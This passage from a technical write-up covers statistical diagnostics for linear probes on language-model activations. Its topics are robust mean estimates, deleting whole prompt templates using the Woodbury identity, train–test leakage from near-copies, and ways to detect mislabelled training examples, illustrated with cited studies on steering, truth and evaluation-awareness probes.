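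When $d\ge n-1$, the corrected probe loses this advantage. With the pseudo-inverse of the overall covariance, as Carmichael and Marron describe, the training scores collapse to one value per class, as they do after full whitening.

### What the accuracy comparison leaves open

Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared three probes. Peak balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference-of-means probe (layer 14), 0.92 for the logistic probe (layer 20) and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected probe (layer 26). They also trained a classifier without activations, using only the type of conflict, the styles of the two instructions and which side each was on. It reached 0.80, so the difference-of-means probe was barely more accurate than a classifier using these labels alone.

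The comparison covers accuracy, direction and steering, but not the effect of deleting examples, so it doesn't show whether the plain means did worse because they ignore covariance or because a few activations distorted them. The second explanation looks unlikely. With 2,500 examples per class, deleting one activation would turn the direction by one degree only if that activation lay about 44 times as far from its class mean as the two class means are from each other, at right angles to the line between them. The probes also read the last token of the prompt, where extreme norms are rare. The exact formula for the effect of a deletion could settle the question without refitting.

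### Trimmed and robust means

Replacing the mean with a robust estimate of the centre limits the pull of extreme activations. Anderson and Phillips (2025) compared many such estimates in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Median of means splits the data into chunks, averages each chunk and takes the median of those averages in each coordinate. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples.

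The geometric median limits influence because the unit vectors from it to the examples sum to zero, so each example has the same pull at any distance. Suppose that 99 positives lie about 30 from their centre in widely scattered directions, and that the class means are again 10 apart. A hundredth positive, at right angles to the line between the means, then moves the geometric median by roughly 0.3 whether it is 30 or 3,000 away. If it is 3,000 away, deleting it turns the direction by about 1.7 degrees, compared with 72 when using the mean. However, the exact deletion formula no longer applies.

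*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the arithmetic mean of all activations with their geometric median in 19 models. The two nearly agreed in 15. In the other four, a few extreme tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median, and in three of these the cosine between the two was only 0.29 to 0.72. Trimmed means and coordinate-wise medians worked as well as the geometric median. The four models with large differences were two image models and two text encoders, not generative language models. In a difference of means, outliers that are equally common in both classes would also partly cancel.

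A single extreme activation is easy to detect because it lies far from the centre. Anderson and Phillips note that a tight cluster of bad examples at an ordinary distance from the centre is harder to detect, because no member looks unusual by itself. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested this kind of corruption on steering vectors computed as differences of means. They used three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours, such as power-seeking and myopia. For each behaviour, they trained on 800 contrast pairs, tested on 200 questions, and corrupted up to 40 percent of the training pairs in one of three ways.

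Simple averages predict what each kind of corruption should do to $\delta$ when it affects a fraction $q$ of the pairs:

| Corruption | Expected vector | At $q=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random text in both members | $(1-q)\,\delta$ | 30% shorter, no turn |
| Swapped labels | $(1-2q)\,\delta$ | 60% shorter, no turn |
| Pairs for another behaviour, with vector $\delta'$ | $(1-q)\,\delta+q\,\delta'$ | turn depends on $\delta'$ |

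If $\delta'$ is as long as $\delta$ and the cosine between them is $-0.67$, as for one pair of behaviours in the study, the last kind turns the vector by 24 degrees and shortens it by 45 percent. If the cosine is 0.80, it turns the vector by 11 degrees.

The measured vectors followed this pattern. Random text and swapped labels mostly shortened them, while pairs for another behaviour also changed their direction. Steering usually still worked when 10 to 20 percent of the pairs were corrupted. With more corruption, swapped labels weakened steering considerably, and pairs for another behaviour could also introduce that behaviour. Shortening would not affect a probe used only to rank activations, so swapped labels should harm detection less than they harm steering at a fixed strength.

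Most robust estimates barely improved on the ordinary mean. One of the more elaborate methods, which had done best on Gaussian data in Anderson and Phillips's comparison, often found no outliers. The exception was Lee and Valiant's estimator, which starts from a rough estimate of the centre and reduces or removes the weight of the activations farthest from it. With random text, it matched the results from uncorrupted data up to 30 percent corruption, and with swapped labels it came close, mainly by restoring the vector's length. It was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. For example, when power-seeking pairs replaced some of the wealth-seeking ones, it moved the vector closer to power-seeking, apparently because it treated the correct pairs as outliers. Training on 8,068 pairs instead of 800 did not change the results much.

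These experiments corrupted many examples of ordinary size, so they do not test how well the estimators handle one enormous activation. The case for robust estimators in that situation is mostly mathematical. A robust mean also cannot correct for wording that most prompts in a class share, because that wording shifts the centre it estimates. A robust mean is still useful for checking the ordinary one. If the probe directions computed from the two differ by more than a few degrees, the exact deletion formula shows which activations shift the ordinary mean most.

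## What if the decisive unit is a prompt or a template rather than one activation?

Wording that many prompts share can determine a probe's direction even when no single activation does. Deleting one prompt leaves the same wording in the others, so each leave-one-out refit changes the probe little and Cook's distance stays low. Measuring how much the probe depends on the wording requires refitting it without any of the prompts that share that wording.

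### Where near-copies come from

Tokens from the same prompt have similar activations because they share a topic and draw on the same context. In an all-token dataset, they usually share a label too. A thousand tokens from ten prompts therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand tokens from a thousand prompts. For this reason, *EpiKV* (2026), which tests a method for discarding tokens from a reasoning model's memory, counts reasoning traces rather than tokens as its sample size. On one set of competition problems, its sample was 11 traces.

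Templates produce both identical and similar activations. If a hundred prompts open with the same instruction, each token of that instruction has the same activation in all hundred, as a shared BOS token does. From the first word that differs, the activations vary but still have a part in common. A dataset of last-token activations therefore contains near-copies rather than exact copies.

Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the cluster size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this correction to models' responses to templated prompts. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29 percent of the number of responses.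 The design effect concerns the precision of an average, but the same expression appears in the formula for deleting a template.

### Deleting a whole group in one step

The one-step estimate extends directly to a group $G$ of $k$ examples if we add up the members' gradients and remove the curvature of every member from the Hessian:

$$\Delta_G=\Big(H-\sum_{i\in G}s_i\,x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in G}(p_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

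This formula appears to require a new $d\times d$ inverse for every group. The Woodbury identity, which generalizes Sherman–Morrison to several examples, reduces that to a $k\times k$ inverse. Let $K$ be the block of the hat matrix for the group, with entries $K_{ij}=\sqrt{s_is_j}\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j$, and let $X_G$, $S_G$, $p_G$ and $y_G$ be the group's activations, weights, probabilities and labels. Then

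$$\Delta_G=H^{-1}X_G^\top S_G^{1/2}\,(I-K)^{-1}\,S_G^{-1/2}(p_G-y_G).$$

When the group is a single example, $K$ is the leverage $h$, and the formula reduces to the usual division by $1-h$. For a template with 50 prompts, the only extra computation is inverting one $50\times50$ matrix.

The influence function sets $K$ to zero in this formula. The sum of one-step estimates (the rescaled influence function) keeps the diagonal of $K$, which contains the leverages, but drops the off-diagonal entries. Those entries measure how much the group's members overlap, and they can matter far more than the diagonal for prompts built from one template.

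A group's leverage can be measured by the largest eigenvalue of $K$, which is the largest share of the fit's curvature that the group supplies in any direction. Econometricians use a simpler measure for linear regression, the sum of the members' leverages. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a cluster has high leverage if this sum is well above the number of coefficients divided by the number of clusters. For a penalized probe, the effective degrees of freedom would replace the number of coefficients. However, the sum cannot distinguish twenty copies of one activation from twenty activations at right angles, even though deleting these two groups has very different effects.

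### Twenty identical copies

Suppose a dataset contains twenty copies of one activation, all with the same label and each with a leverage of 0.045. That is close to 0.05, the maximum for each of twenty identical copies, but it would not stand out in most datasets.

The one-step estimate for a single copy is $1/(1-0.045)=1.05$ times the influence function. For all twenty copies together, every entry of $K$ is 0.045, so its largest eigenvalue is $20\times0.045=0.9$ and the joint step is $1/(1-0.9)=10$ times the influence function. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) proved this relation for any number of copies in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*.

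Exact refits in one example show what the factor of 10 means. Suppose the copies have label 1 and are orthogonal to all the other activations, with $\lambda=1$ and no intercept. A leverage of 0.045 then implies a norm of about 60 and a score of 9.00. The table shows how far that score falls after some or all of the copies are deleted.

| Copies deleted | Refit | Joint Newton step | Sum of one-step estimates | Influence function |
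|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 19 | 2.65 | 5.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

All the estimates are nearly right for deleting one copy, but adding them up understates the effect of deleting all twenty. Even exact leave-one-out refits, summed over the twenty copies, would give a fall of only 0.92. As copies are removed, the residuals of the remaining ones grow and make up for most of the loss. With one copy left, the score is still 71 percent of its original value.

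Grouping therefore has to include every paraphrase of a template, because someone who deletes nineteen prompts and misses one from the same template could conclude that the template hardly matters.

The joint step is exact in the last row because no other activation shares the copies' direction. In the row above, it predicts a fall more than twice as large as the true one. It is therefore useful for choosing which groups to refit, but it does not replace the refit.

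### Near-copies and the condition for adding estimates

Real prompts on one template overlap without being identical. Suppose that all $k$ members have leverage $h$, that every off-diagonal entry of $K$ is $\rho h$, and that the probe fits them all equally well with the same label. The joint step is then larger than the influence function by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-h\,[1+(k-1)\rho]},$$

which contains the design effect. For twenty examples with a leverage of 0.045:

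| Overlap $\rho$ | Joint step relative to influence function |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 10 |

Unlike the ordinary cosine, the overlap here uses the inverse Hessian, which gives little weight to directions with high curvature. So two prompts can have a high cosine because of an offset common to the whole dataset and still overlap little in $K$.

A template is most dangerous when it occurs mainly with one label. If it appears equally often with both labels, and the probe fits both equally well, the positives' and negatives' pulls along the shared wording cancel, and the factor is only $1/(1-h(1-\rho))$, at most 1.05 in this example.

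Rubinstein and Hopkins proved a bound for sums of one-step estimates, but it requires these overlaps to be small, a condition they call incoherence. It also limits the number of removed examples to $1/(2\delta C_R)$, where $\delta$ is the largest off-diagonal entry of the hat matrix and $C_R=1/(1-h_{\max})$, with $h_{\max}$ the largest leverage. If no off-diagonal entry or leverage in the dataset exceeds the copies' 0.045, the limit is ten, so the theorem does not cover deleting all twenty. Even for ten copies, the joint step is 1.8 times the influence-function estimate, while the sum of one-step estimates is only 1.05 times that estimate.

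### The group experiments of 2019

The best-known experiments on group deletion seem at first to contradict these calculations. Koh and colleagues fitted ridge-penalized logistic regressions to five datasets: hospital records, spam emails, dog and fish images, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. They drew some groups at random and built others, for example from a single cluster of features or gradients, to make the influence function as inaccurate as possible.

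They refitted the model without each of 1,700 groups per dataset (somewhat fewer for the digits). Each group contained between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data. They measured how each removal changed the prediction and loss on a test example, and the loss on the removed examples. The influence function ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 with the actual effects across datasets and measures. But it consistently underestimated the size of the effects, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. A joint Newton step was far more accurate on most of the datasets they tried it on, and its largest errors were on the hospital records.

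These results are weaker evidence about templates than they appear. To form a cluster-based group of a given size, Koh and colleagues picked a cluster at least that large and drew examples from it at random, so many of these deletions left part of the cluster in the training data. In the twenty-copy example, deleting ten copies has a modest effect, which the influence function understates by about a quarter. The tenfold error comes from the last few deletions.

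They also studied groups that arose naturally. In the chemical–disease data, 28 automatic rules supplied the labels, and the influence function ranked the effects of removing each rule's examples almost perfectly. But an example labelled by several rules appeared once for each rule, so removing one rule's examples left the other copies in place. For the 380 crowdworkers who wrote the sentences in MultiNLI, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86. The number of sentences a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, so the largest template in a probe dataset may not be the most influential.

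Koh and colleagues also showed that good rankings are not guaranteed. In one counterexample, they drew 120 points from two overlapping Gaussian classes in 60 dimensions and selected the pairs of points for which the influence function and the Newton step differed most in direction. They then constructed a test point on which the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. The other counterexample has repeated points on two perpendicular axes, at different distances from the origin. As copies are removed, the true effect grows much faster for one axis than for the other, so a group with a small estimated influence can have a large effect. The first failure came from adversarial selection, but repeated prompts could produce the second by accident.

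According to later theory, the rankings are good because all groups need about the same correction. But a group of twenty scattered examples can need a correction of 1.05 and a group of twenty copies a correction of 10, so the rankings can fail when a dataset contains both. In 2026, Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that even for the worst set of $k$ examples, the sum of one-step estimates differs from the joint step by at most about $(kd+k^2)/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof assumes independent Gaussian features, so it doesn't apply to examples that share a template.

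### Changing the wording of an evaluation prompt

The clearest evidence on prompt wording in language models comes from difference-of-means directions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a single-author preprint, Noël (2026) examined directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. He wrote six framings that present a task as part of an evaluation, such as a monitored oversight trial, and six that present it as ordinary use, such as a private chat. He wrapped the same task texts in each framing and computed a direction for each of the 36 pairings of an evaluation framing with an ordinary one, in ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

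| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same framings, disjoint halves of the tasks | 0.9995 |
| Same framings, one task against the full set | 0.9925 |
| Different pairs of framings | 0.3749 |

Changing the tasks hardly affected the direction, while changing the framings turned it by about 68 degrees on average. The result also held with only the last token, where the cosines were 0.98 for the same framings and 0.35 for different ones. It therefore does not depend on averaging over all the tokens, which might let a long framing outweigh a short task.

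Leave-one-out diagnostics would miss this dependence. A cosine of 0.9925 is an angle of 7 degrees, and by the exact formula for contrast pairs, deleting one such task from a set of 100 would turn the direction by less than a tenth of a degree. Each task would correctly appear to have little influence, because the task text is the same on both sides of the contrast. It largely cancels in the difference, leaving mainly the effect of the framings.

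The average of 0.3749 also mixes two kinds of comparison, because some of the 36 pairs share one of their framings. Noël attributes 27.3 percent of the directions' variance to a part all the pairs share, 39.9 percent to the evaluation framing and 31.5 percent to the deployment framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.67 for directions with the same evaluation framing, 0.59 for those with the same deployment framing, and 0.27 when both differ. Averaging these cosines over all the pairs gives the reported 0.375.

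Noël changed wordings rather than deleting them from a mixed dataset, but his shares allow a rough estimate of what deletion would do. If an experimenter pooled all 36 pairs in equal numbers, and their difference vectors had similar lengths, removing one of the six evaluation framings would turn the mean direction by about 10 degrees. That is much less than 68 degrees, because five other framings remain, but over a hundred times the effect of deleting a task. If the dataset has only one evaluation framing, deletion cannot measure the dependence on it, because no other framing would remain.

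The stability across tasks also depends on how the items in the dataset vary. Noël repeated the one-item test on contrast sets released by Archit Manek, whose items differ in surface form. The direction from a single item had a cosine of 0.138 with the full direction, although the directions from disjoint halves still had a cosine of 0.931 with each other. Individual items matter more in such a dataset, so deleting one item at a time would be more informative.

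Wording mattered less in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which compares truth probes for the same task under different prompt templates. Probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned, but probes trained without an instruction had mostly low cosine similarity with those trained on prompts that asked whether a statement was correct. Noël's framings differ in the situation they describe as well as their wording, which may be why their directions differ more. It may therefore make sense to put paraphrases of one instruction in the same group for deletion and different instructions in separate groups.

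The choice of prompt can also affect a probe's accuracy more than sampling does. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), a language model wrote five deliberately different prompts for each of six test sets, and each prompt was used to generate training data. With 590 samples per prompt, the AUROC of the resulting probes differed by 0.01 to 0.23 between prompts. The standard deviation between random draws from one prompt's data was only 0.004 to 0.016. If a whole training set came from one such prompt, random draws from it would make the probe look stable but would not show how much its AUROC depended on the choice of prompt.

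### Refits without a prompt or a template

A leave-one-prompt-out refit removes every token of one prompt. It suits all-token datasets, where deleting a single token is almost meaningless. A leave-one-template-out refit removes every prompt built on one template. Both procedures repeat any preprocessing without the removed group, refit the probe with the same penalty, and measure how far its direction turns and how much the scores change, as for a single deletion.

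Leaving out one group at a time takes fewer refits than ordinary leave-one-out because there are fewer groups than examples. A dataset with 1,200 prompts on 20 templates needs 20 refits when grouped by template. For least squares, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) computes every leave-one-cluster-out fit exactly, without refitting, by subtracting the cluster's contribution from $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. The joint Newton step is the logistic counterpart, but it is approximate.

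Removing 60 of 1,200 prompts would change the probe somewhat even if the template had no special role. A fair comparison is to repeatedly remove 60 random prompts spread over all the templates, with the same balance of labels. Only the change beyond what these random deletions produce reflects the shared wording.

A prompt often belongs to more than one group. Noël's prompts, for example, can be grouped by framing (evaluation or deployment) or by task. Deleting by task has tiny effects and deleting by framing probably has large ones, so it makes sense to refit the probe leaving out each group in turn, under each kind of grouping.

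If a template and a label always occur together in the training set, deleting examples cannot separate their effects. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that a standard probe for evaluation prompts misclassified more than 94 percent of benchmark-formatted deployment prompts as evaluations. If all the evaluation prompts in a training set look like benchmarks, the prompts that remain after leaving out one benchmark template still share that format, so the probe's direction may barely change. In the paper, a probe trained instead on a paired dataset, where each format occurred with both labels, learned to distinguish evaluation from deployment.

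When every template has both labels, we can also remove the effect of shared wording from the activations before fitting, by subtracting each template's mean activation from the activations of its prompts. Econometricians do the same with cluster fixed effects, which are equivalent to subtracting each cluster's mean from its observations (*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, 2022). Unlike standardization over the whole dataset, this step uses only each template's own data, so deleting one template doesn't change the processed activations of the others. If a template has only one label, subtracting its mean would remove part of the concept along with the wording.

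### Keeping groups together in the test data

Near-copies cause the same problem when they fall on both sides of a train–test split. The probe is then tested on prompts it has in effect already fitted, so the test score does not measure how well it would handle new wording.

Splitting related examples between the training and test data can make a probe's measured accuracy too high or too low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data. The probe tended to give the test member its partner's label, and its accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping pairs together raised the accuracy to 0.56.

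More often, one would expect a leaky split to inflate the probe's test score. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a logistic probe for malicious prompts on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from the same sources, but 0.912 when the test data came from a dataset entirely excluded from training. Datasets differ in more than their templates, so shared wording may not explain the whole drop.

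Grouping sometimes makes little difference to a probe's measured accuracy. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used probes to detect corrupted reasoning, keeping all variants of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models. This is good evidence that the probes' accuracy did not come from memorizing problems. But very different directions can have similar AUROCs, so the result is not evidence that the probes' directions would stay stable if a template were deleted.

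The right grouping depends on what the probe should generalize to. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) keeps all trials on one passage in the same fold, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves out one of eight scenario types at a time. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds sentences from 340 contexts and eight pairs of group words, such as "man" and "woman". It keeps all sentences from one context in the same fold, including both members of each pair. The same group words can still occur in training and test sentences, so this split tests generalization to new contexts but not to new group words.

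In a deletion study, the train-test split should use the same groups as the refits. Suppose we delete a template from the training data and measure the change in AUROC on test prompts. If the test set contains only new templates, the change shows whether the deleted template helped or harmed generalization. If it includes prompts from the deleted template, the change also reflects how well a probe trained on the other templates classifies those prompts. A random split mixes these two effects in proportions that depend on how common the template is.

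Splitting by template also matters for the folds used to choose $\lambda$. If every template appears in both the training and validation folds, fitting a template's quirks improves the validation score, and cross-validation will probably select too weak a penalty. A weaker penalty raises the leverages, so the choice of folds can change which examples look influential.

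## How can a mislabelled prompt be told apart from an atypical activation?

A mislabelled prompt and an atypical activation can both have a large effect on a probe, but an experimenter would want to correct a wrong label and usually keep an atypical activation. Two numbers help to tell them apart, though the experimenter still needs to read the prompt. The first is the score that a probe fitted to the other examples would give the activation, and the second is how precisely those examples determine that score.

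### Four kinds of example

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses true and false statements about the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the meanings of words. It also uses statements about fictional things and about invented names that no language model is likely to have seen. The city dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 700 about fictional places.

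Suppose we fit a truth probe to the city statements, labelling true statements 1 and everything else 0, as in their baseline. The table gives hypothetical placements for four of the statements.

| | Typical activation | Atypical activation |
|---|---|---|
| **Other examples support the label** | Ordinary: "The city of Surat is located in India", labelled true | Atypical but consistent: "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", labelled not true |
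| **Other examples contradict the label** | Wrong or borderline label: "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic", labelled true | Atypical and contradictory: "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", labelled true |

When examples far outnumber dimensions, the residual and leverage from a single fit are usually enough to sort the examples. In the vasoconstriction data, observation 4 has a large residual and ordinary leverage, which puts it in the lower left cell. Observation 31 has the highest leverage and a modest residual, which puts it in the upper right cell.

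### Why the fitted residual misleads

A weakly penalized probe with more dimensions than training examples fits nearly every training label, including the wrong ones. In the earlier orthogonal example, the activation of norm 10 had a residual of only 0.034. If we flipped its label and refit the probe, the residual would be just as small, so a small residual here is not evidence that the label is right.

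The approximation from the section on refits describes what happens between this extreme and the classical case. If $g$ is the score that a probe fitted to the other examples gives the activation, its score in the full fit is

$$z=g+V(y-p),\qquad V=x^\top H_{(-i)}^{-1}x .$$

$V$ is large when the other examples supply little curvature in the direction of the activation. It determines how far the example can move its own score towards its label. The next table applies the formula to four examples, all labelled true.

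| Kind | $g$ | $V$ | Fitted residual | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Wrong label, typical activation | −3 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Atypical but consistent | 3 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Atypical and contradictory | −3 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The first and last examples have almost the same residual, but when each is left out, a probe fitted to the remaining examples gives odds of 20 to 1 for the first example's label and 20 to 1 against the last's. Searching by residual would therefore find the wrong label on the typical activation but miss the atypical activation whose label conflicts with the other examples.

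Leverage separates the atypical examples here, but a confident fit can bring it close to zero, as it did for observation 32. Dividing $h/(1-h)$ by $s=p(1-p)$ recovers $V$, which is a better measure of how atypical the activation is.

### The deleted score

In practice we know $z$ and want $g$. Taking the inner product of $x$ with the one-step estimate of the weights (counting the intercept as a weight) gives the estimate that Yadlowsky and colleagues use:

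$$g\approx z+\frac{(p-y)\,x^\top H^{-1}x}{1-h}.$$

This is the deleted score, and the label minus the probability it implies is the deleted residual. A simpler form needs only the leverage and the fitted probability. Let $q$ be the fitted probability of the label that the example actually has. Substituting $x^\top H^{-1}x=h/s$ gives the deleted score in favour of that label as

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\frac{h}{q(1-h)} .$$

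The formula stays the same when the probe uses class weights, as long as $h$ includes them. It also gives the leverage above which a confident fit hides that the other examples contradict the label. The deleted score predicts the opposite label when $h$ exceeds 0.66 at $q=0.9$, 0.82 at $q=0.99$ and 0.87 at $q=0.999$.

I used the leverages that statsmodels lists for the vasoconstriction data to estimate how each outcome's probability changes when its observation is left out of the fit. The probability falls from 0.07 to 0.02 for observation 4 and from 0.72 to 0.62 for observation 31. The other observations therefore still support observation 31's outcome, though less strongly than the full fit implies.

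Error in the one-step estimate carries over to the deleted score, but even a large error may not change the conclusion. In the toy case with one wrong label among a hundred, the odd example's deleted score is 5.51, while the refit gives 7.22. Both are strong evidence against its label of 0.

$V$ also indicates how much to trust the deleted score $g$. A ridge penalty of $\lambda$ is equivalent to a normal prior with variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight. Under the usual normal approximation to the posterior, the deleted score then has variance $V$. Averaging the predicted probability over this uncertainty is roughly the same as dividing $g$ by $\sqrt{1+\pi V/8}$ before converting it to a probability.

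For the two contradicted examples in the table, the label "true" then has a probability of 0.06 when $V=0.5$ and 0.38 when $V=100$. The first label is probably wrong, at least judging by the other labels. The other examples are only weak evidence for or against the second label. The reliability of this calculation depends on the penalty, because a very small $\lambda$ makes $V$ large for almost every example when $d>n$.

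### The mislabelled-image test

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested how well these estimates handle a known wrong label, using their truck and automobile images. They picked a test image at random, flipped its label, added it to the training set and fitted the probe. They then estimated how much removing the image would change its own score, and compared the estimate with the actual change after refitting without it. The influence function tended to underestimate the change, as expected for an example that the rest of the data contradict, while the rescaled estimates were much closer. This comparison tests the formula directly, because adding the rescaled estimate to the fitted score gives exactly the deleted score.

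The experimenters already knew which image was wrong, and the test measured the size of an effect without measuring how high that image would rank among the other training images. The image was also the only planted error, so no other planted error could support it.

### Wrong labels that support one another

A deleted score is reliable only if the remaining labels are mostly right. If several examples in one region have the same wrong label, deleting one leaves the others still pulling the fit toward that label. Statisticians call this masking. For least squares, *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) relates the degree of masking to the examples' residuals, their leverages and the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix.

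A single companion can be enough. Suppose that several false statements have the same activation, that the rest of the data gives this activation a score of $-2$, and that $V=10$ when we leave all of them out. If one of them has the label "true", its deleted score is $-2$, which contradicts the label. If two have that label, each has a deleted score of $+0.90$, and with four the deleted score is $+1.90$. (These values are refits under the assumption that the curvature from the rest of the data stays constant.)

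Wrong labels can also make a correct one look wrong. Suppose the dataset contains three of these false statements, two labelled "true" and one correctly labelled "false". The correctly labelled one has a deleted score of $+1.54$, firmly against its label. The two mislabelled ones each have a deleted score of $-0.34$, only slightly against theirs. Someone who removes the example with the score most strongly against its label and then refits would remove the correctly labelled one first. Each remaining wrong label would then push the other's deleted score towards "true".

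Deleting neighbours together avoids this problem. With the group notation of the previous section, the joint Newton step gives the deleted scores of a group $G$ as

$$g_G\approx z_G+S_G^{-1/2}K(I-K)^{-1}S_G^{-1/2}(p_G-y_G).$$

For each example, $G$ could contain that example and the ten others that overlap with it most in the hat matrix. It also makes sense to group examples by annotator, labelling rule or generating prompt when these are recorded, because examples from the same source are likely to have similar mistakes.

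Some evidence suggests that real label errors cluster. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) benchmarks detectors on 19 datasets labelled by heuristic rules. The errors in these labels concentrate where the rules disagree or cover the data poorly, and the paper describes this noise as more realistic than random flips. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a second labeller disagreed with the original label on 33 multiple-choice items. On 18 of them, it chose the one alternative that the study had paired with the original answer as easily confused, about twice as often as expected by chance. The study estimates that such errors in 3.5 percent of the training labels would lower its classifier's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for random errors.

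### How common label errors are

Published estimates of the label error rate in probe datasets vary widely. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong in their 163,016 transcripts for training deception probes (95 percent interval 0.57 to 0.99 percent). They first filtered the data with language-model judges, then measured the remaining errors against the verdicts of another model, which could also call a transcript ambiguous or unverifiable.

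In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The majority verdict of three language models differed from the label for 25 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen sentences. An earlier check with human raters had found 13 percent disagreement.

The share of labels that are wrong largely determines how useful a list of suspected errors is. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of the wrong labels and 5 percent of the right ones in a dataset of 1,200 statements. If 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong, it flags about 68 statements, of which 8 are mislabelled. If 25 percent are wrong, it flags 315, of which 270 are mislabelled.

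Kantamneni and colleagues also fitted a logistic probe to Gemma-2-9B activations with the original CoLA labels. Among the sentences labelled grammatical, the five that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical included "In front of them happen" and "An example of these substances be tobacco". The language models also classified all five as ungrammatical, so the probe's disagreements with the labels did reveal labelling errors.

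But the logistic probe did considerably worse than a classifier that used a single component from a sparse autoencoder when tested on held-out sentences whose original labels the language models had overruled. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned components. The probe probably did worse because of large-scale masking, meaning that it had learned the pattern in the wrong labels and reproduced it. Its deleted scores would then miss many of the errors, even if the sentences it ranked as most suspect really were mislabelled.

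### Comparing detectors

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, planted wrong labels and anomalous examples in three image and three tabular datasets, then compared four ways of turning influence scores into a list of suspect examples. All four used TracIn, which adds up products of examples' gradients over the course of training. The study computed TracIn from the last layer's weights, so the setting is fairly close to a probe on learned features.

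Self-influence, the TracIn influence of an example on itself, was best at finding labels flipped at random. It worked well when more than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and less well at lower rates. It did substantially worse when all the wrong labels came from one class, but that condition also had fewer wrong labels, so the drop may not be due to masking. Summing signed influences over a validation set worked worst, because positive and negative values cancelled.

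None of the four reliably found anomalies. In one test, the anomalies in an image dataset were pictures from a different dataset, all with one arbitrarily chosen label. The network learned to classify them perfectly, and no signal separated them from the clean images. The formula for a logistic probe suggests why. The gradient of an example's loss is $(p-y)x$, so each training step adds a multiple of

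$$(p-y)^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

to its self-influence. This quantity depends on the residual and the norm but not on isolation. Once the probe fits an atypical example well, its self-influence stops growing.

If all four activations in the second table above have the same norm, the contribution at the end of training is about 400 times as large for the wrong label on a typical activation as for the ordinary example, but only 1.6 times as large for the atypical and contradictory example. Scores from early in training may work better, because the fit has not yet adapted to individual examples. On one tabular dataset, self-influence from the first pass alone identified all the planted rare-class examples, whereas the total over all passes identified almost none.

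Cross-validated loss is a simpler detector. This method splits the data into five folds, refits the probe without each fold in turn, and ranks the examples by their loss in the fit that left them out. It takes five refits and has no one-step approximation error. It also reduces masking slightly, because two examples with the same wrong label are left out together about one time in five, or always if the folds keep related prompts together. But each probe trains on only 80 percent of the data, and the ranking depends somewhat on how the data is split. Deleted scores avoid both drawbacks and are available once $V$ has been computed. An example that ranks high by both methods is a stronger candidate for mislabelling than one that ranks high by only one.

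A nearest-neighbour check compares each label with those of the most similar activations. It needs no probe and does not assume that the concept is linear. However, activations are often similar because the statements share wording, not because they share a truth value. A true statement and its negation have nearly all the same words but opposite labels, so the check could flag both even when both labels are correct. A probe in the previous section failed in the same way, giving held-out statements the labels of their near-identical partners. Massive coordinates can also dominate the distances. Nobody seems to have compared these two baselines with deleted scores on language-model activations, so the comparison here is inferred from how the methods work.

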